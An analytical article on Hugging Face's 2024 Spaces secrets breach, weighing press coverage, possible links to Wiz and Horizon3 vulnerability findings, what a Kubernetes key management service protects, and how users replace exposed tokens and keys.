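Hugging Face said in the notice that it had detected access to the platform "specifically related to Spaces secrets". As a result, it had "suspicions" that someone might have read a subset of those secrets, as quoted in TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. A company can be left with only suspicions when its logs show that an intruder entered a system but not which records the intruder opened.

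Much of the coverage missed this distinction. Bleeping Computer's headline, repeated in SoS-VO's *AI Platform Hugging Face Says Hackers Stole Auth Tokens From Spaces*, wrongly attributed a claim of theft to the company. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024) presented the exposure of tokens and keys as fact. Kovacs did the same in the headline of *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*, but wrote in the article that the access "may have exposed" secrets.

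The intruder may have reached some of the secrets. Hugging Face cancelled the access tokens stored among those it believed the intruder had reached, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*, so it must have had some idea of which ones were at risk. But cancelling a token does less harm than leaving a stolen one active, so the company had good reason to do it on suspicion alone.

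### What is still unknown

Hugging Face did not identify the intruder or say how many users the breach affected. The company did not immediately reply when reporters asked about either, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. TechTarget suggested that the breach could be substantial because Hugging Face had urged all users to act. That advice is weak evidence of the breach's size, since a company that can't tell which secrets an intruder read would give the same advice after a small breach.

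Nobody appears to have publicly traced a later theft or an altered model to the breach. This is only slightly reassuring, because if a thief used a stolen key at another company, the evidence would be in that company's records, and the key's owner might never connect the misuse with Hugging Face.

Hugging Face promised to keep investigating but does not seem to have published the cause of the breach. By contrast, in July 2026, within days of detecting its next major intrusion, it named the two weaknesses that had let the attacker in. By the end of the month it had also released a technical timeline that Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called "extremely detailed". The company may never have learned as much about the 2024 intruder, or it may have withheld some of what it learned.

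### Was there a link to Wiz's findings?

The notice came eight weeks after Wiz's report, so the two may be connected. Wiz had shown that a user could overwrite other customers' applications in the shared container registry, and an altered application would have received its owner's secrets.

However, Hugging Face had announced in April that it had fixed the flaws. They could have caused the breach only if an attacker got in before the fixes and went unnoticed for weeks, or found a gap that the fixes left open. Both are possible, but there is no public evidence for either.

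The timing of the breach is weak evidence that it was connected to Wiz's research. People were reporting security problems in AI software so often that spring that an intrusion in almost any week would have come soon after a published flaw. Alongside the breach, SC Media listed several such problems from the previous six months, including the Lasso and Wiz findings, attacks on Ray (a framework for running AI programs), and a flaw in a Python package that more than 6,000 models depended on. SC Media did not claim that Wiz's research had anything to do with the breach.

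### Another way to read secrets

There was at least one other way to obtain Spaces secrets at the time. Many Spaces use Gradio, Hugging Face's framework for building an application's web interface. In December 2023 the security company Horizon3 reported two flaws in Gradio that let outsiders read files on the server, including the Space's secrets. Hugging Face fixed each flaw within about a week of its report, according to Horizon3's Naveen Sunkavally in *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets* (Security Boulevard, 2024).

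The fix did not reach Spaces already online, because a Space generally keeps the version of Gradio it had when its owner published it. On 2 June 2024, two days after Hugging Face's notice, Horizon3 restarted the test Space it had built in December. It was still running the old version, and the attack still worked. A "substantial portion" of the other Spaces Horizon3 checked were also out of date.

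Sunkavally wrote that Horizon3 had "no idea" whether anyone had used this method in the breach. The method would be consistent with Hugging Face's statement that only a subset of secrets was at risk, since an attacker could have reached only the Spaces with old versions. But the statement would be equally consistent with an intruder getting into the central store of secrets and reading part of it.

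Hugging Face spent the following week blocking the attack. It added rules to the firewall that inspects incoming web requests, and Horizon3 tested them with different versions of the attack. On 7 June, Hugging Face emailed the owners of outdated Spaces and began showing a warning on its website. Sunkavally expected skilled attackers to find a way around the firewall eventually, so he advised owners to upgrade Gradio as well. If they replaced their secrets but kept the old version of Gradio, an attacker could read the new secrets.

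### What a key management service protects

Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the breach to the police and data-protection authorities. Its main change to how it stores secrets was to add a key management service. It has not published the design, but Spaces run on Kubernetes, and the usual way to use a key management service with Kubernetes is well documented.

By default, Kubernetes stores secrets unencrypted in its database, so anyone who copies the database can read them. With a key management service, the cluster stores each secret encrypted with one key and has a separate service encrypt that key with a second one, as Kubernetes' *Using a KMS provider for data encryption* explains. When a program needs its secret, the cluster uses the separate service to decrypt the first key, then decrypts the secret with it. Microsoft describes the same steps for its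 cloud version.

Someone who steals a copy of the database or an old backup therefore gets nothing useful without access to the separate service. But the cluster decrypts secrets for anyone with permission to request them, including an intruder using a stolen identity that has that permission. Wiz's researchers had read secrets with a node's identity, so encrypting the database would not have stopped them.

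The service also cannot hide a secret from the application that uses it. Hugging Face gives most Spaces their secrets as environment variables, which are settings that a program can read while it runs. The secret is readable by then, so a flaw in the application, such as those in Gradio, can reveal it. The Kubernetes project reminds developers that their applications must still protect a secret after reading it, for instance by keeping it out of logs.

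The project also recommends secrets that expire quickly, which limits how long a thief can use them, however the thief got them. It further recommends alerts when one user reads many secrets at the same time. These could help a company detect someone copying secrets from its store, but probably not someone reading them one by one from running applications.

Encryption also did nothing about copies that the intruder might already have made. Those remained usable until someone cancelled them.

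Hugging Face's choice of a key management service as a repair does not prove that the intruder copied stored secrets, although such a service would be most useful against that kind of theft. The company had pledged to "strengthen the security of our entire infrastructure", according to The Stack's *Hugging Face left with split lip*, and companies often fix several weaknesses after a breach, including some that the intruder never exploited.

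### Replacing stolen secrets

The steps users had to take depended on which secrets they had stored. Suppose a museum's Space answers questions about its collection and has three secrets: a Hugging Face write token for saving visitors' questions to a dataset, a key for fetching photographs from a cloud company, and the password to the museum's catalogue database.

Hugging Face issued the write token, so it can cancel it. The Space then stops saving questions until the museum creates a new token. If the museum used the same token in other programs, those stop too, which is one reason Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use. Cancelling the token doesn't undo anything a thief has already done with it, so the museum should check every repository that the token could change.

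Hugging Face can delete its own copies of the cloud key and the password, but it can't stop the cloud company and the database from accepting them from anyone who has them. The museum has to create a new cloud key, store it with the Space and cancel the old one. If it forgets the last step, the Space will work normally, but the thief will still be able to use the old key. The museum also has to change the password in the database, then update any other program that uses it, such as the ticket desk's software.

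The museum might not have received an email if its Space had held only the cloud key and the password. Kovacs wrote that Hugging Face had notified the affected users, but ITPro and TechTarget mentioned emails only to users whose tokens the company had cancelled. The public notice advised people to replace "any key or token", but it was probably least likely to reach owners who had built a demonstration and moved on to other work, leaving it running with a valid key.

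### The removal of organization tokens

Hugging Face also announced that it had completely removed organization tokens. It said this had increased "traceability and audit capabilities", which makes sense because those tokens did not identify a person.

The announcement is harder to reconcile with what Lasso had reported six months earlier. Lasso's attempts to write with these tokens had failed, and Lanyado wrote that after Hugging Face's repair they were "no longer usable for reading" either. If they could do neither, removing them should have made little difference to anyone's ability to trace activity.

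The December repair may have blocked only the access Lasso had tested, to models and datasets, while some other part of the platform still accepted the tokens. Alternatively, the tokens may have already been useless, and Hugging Face may have overstated the importance of cleaning up old code. The company did not explain what had remained. Its decision to remove the tokens that week does not show that the intruder had used one.

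Organization tokens had a legitimate use, because they let a company's nightly programs keep running after the employee who set them up left. Hugging Face now offers service accounts for this, but only on its Enterprise plan and above. These accounts belong to the organization and use fine-grained tokens.

### The promised end of classic tokens

In the Spaces notice, Hugging Face also made a promise about its ordinary read and write tokens, which it calls "classic". If the museum had stored a fine-grained token limited to its question dataset, rather than a classic write token, a thief could have damaged only that dataset.

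Hugging Face said it planned to deprecate classic tokens completely "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older ones could. It had not done so by August 2026, more than two years later. Its documentation still offered classic read and write tokens alongside fine-grained ones, though it recommended fine-grained tokens for production use. Organizations accept both kinds by default.

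The condition about features allowed Hugging Face to wait. There is also a practical reason for caution, since many people have classic tokens in scripts they rarely look at, and cancelling all the tokens would break those scripts at once. But the company could stop issuing new classic tokens while letting the old ones work for a time, which would at least keep the problem from growing.

Classic tokens appeal to users partly because creating one takes a single choice, whereas creating a fine-grained token means working out which permissions a program needs. In July 2026 the company made this easier by adding ready-made sets of permissions. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists them as Read-Only, Inference, Write, CI/CD (for automated publishing) and Full Access. Full Access presumably grants about as much access as a classic write token, so even if Hugging Face retires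 classic tokens, a hurried user will still be able to give a small demo permission to change everything in the account.
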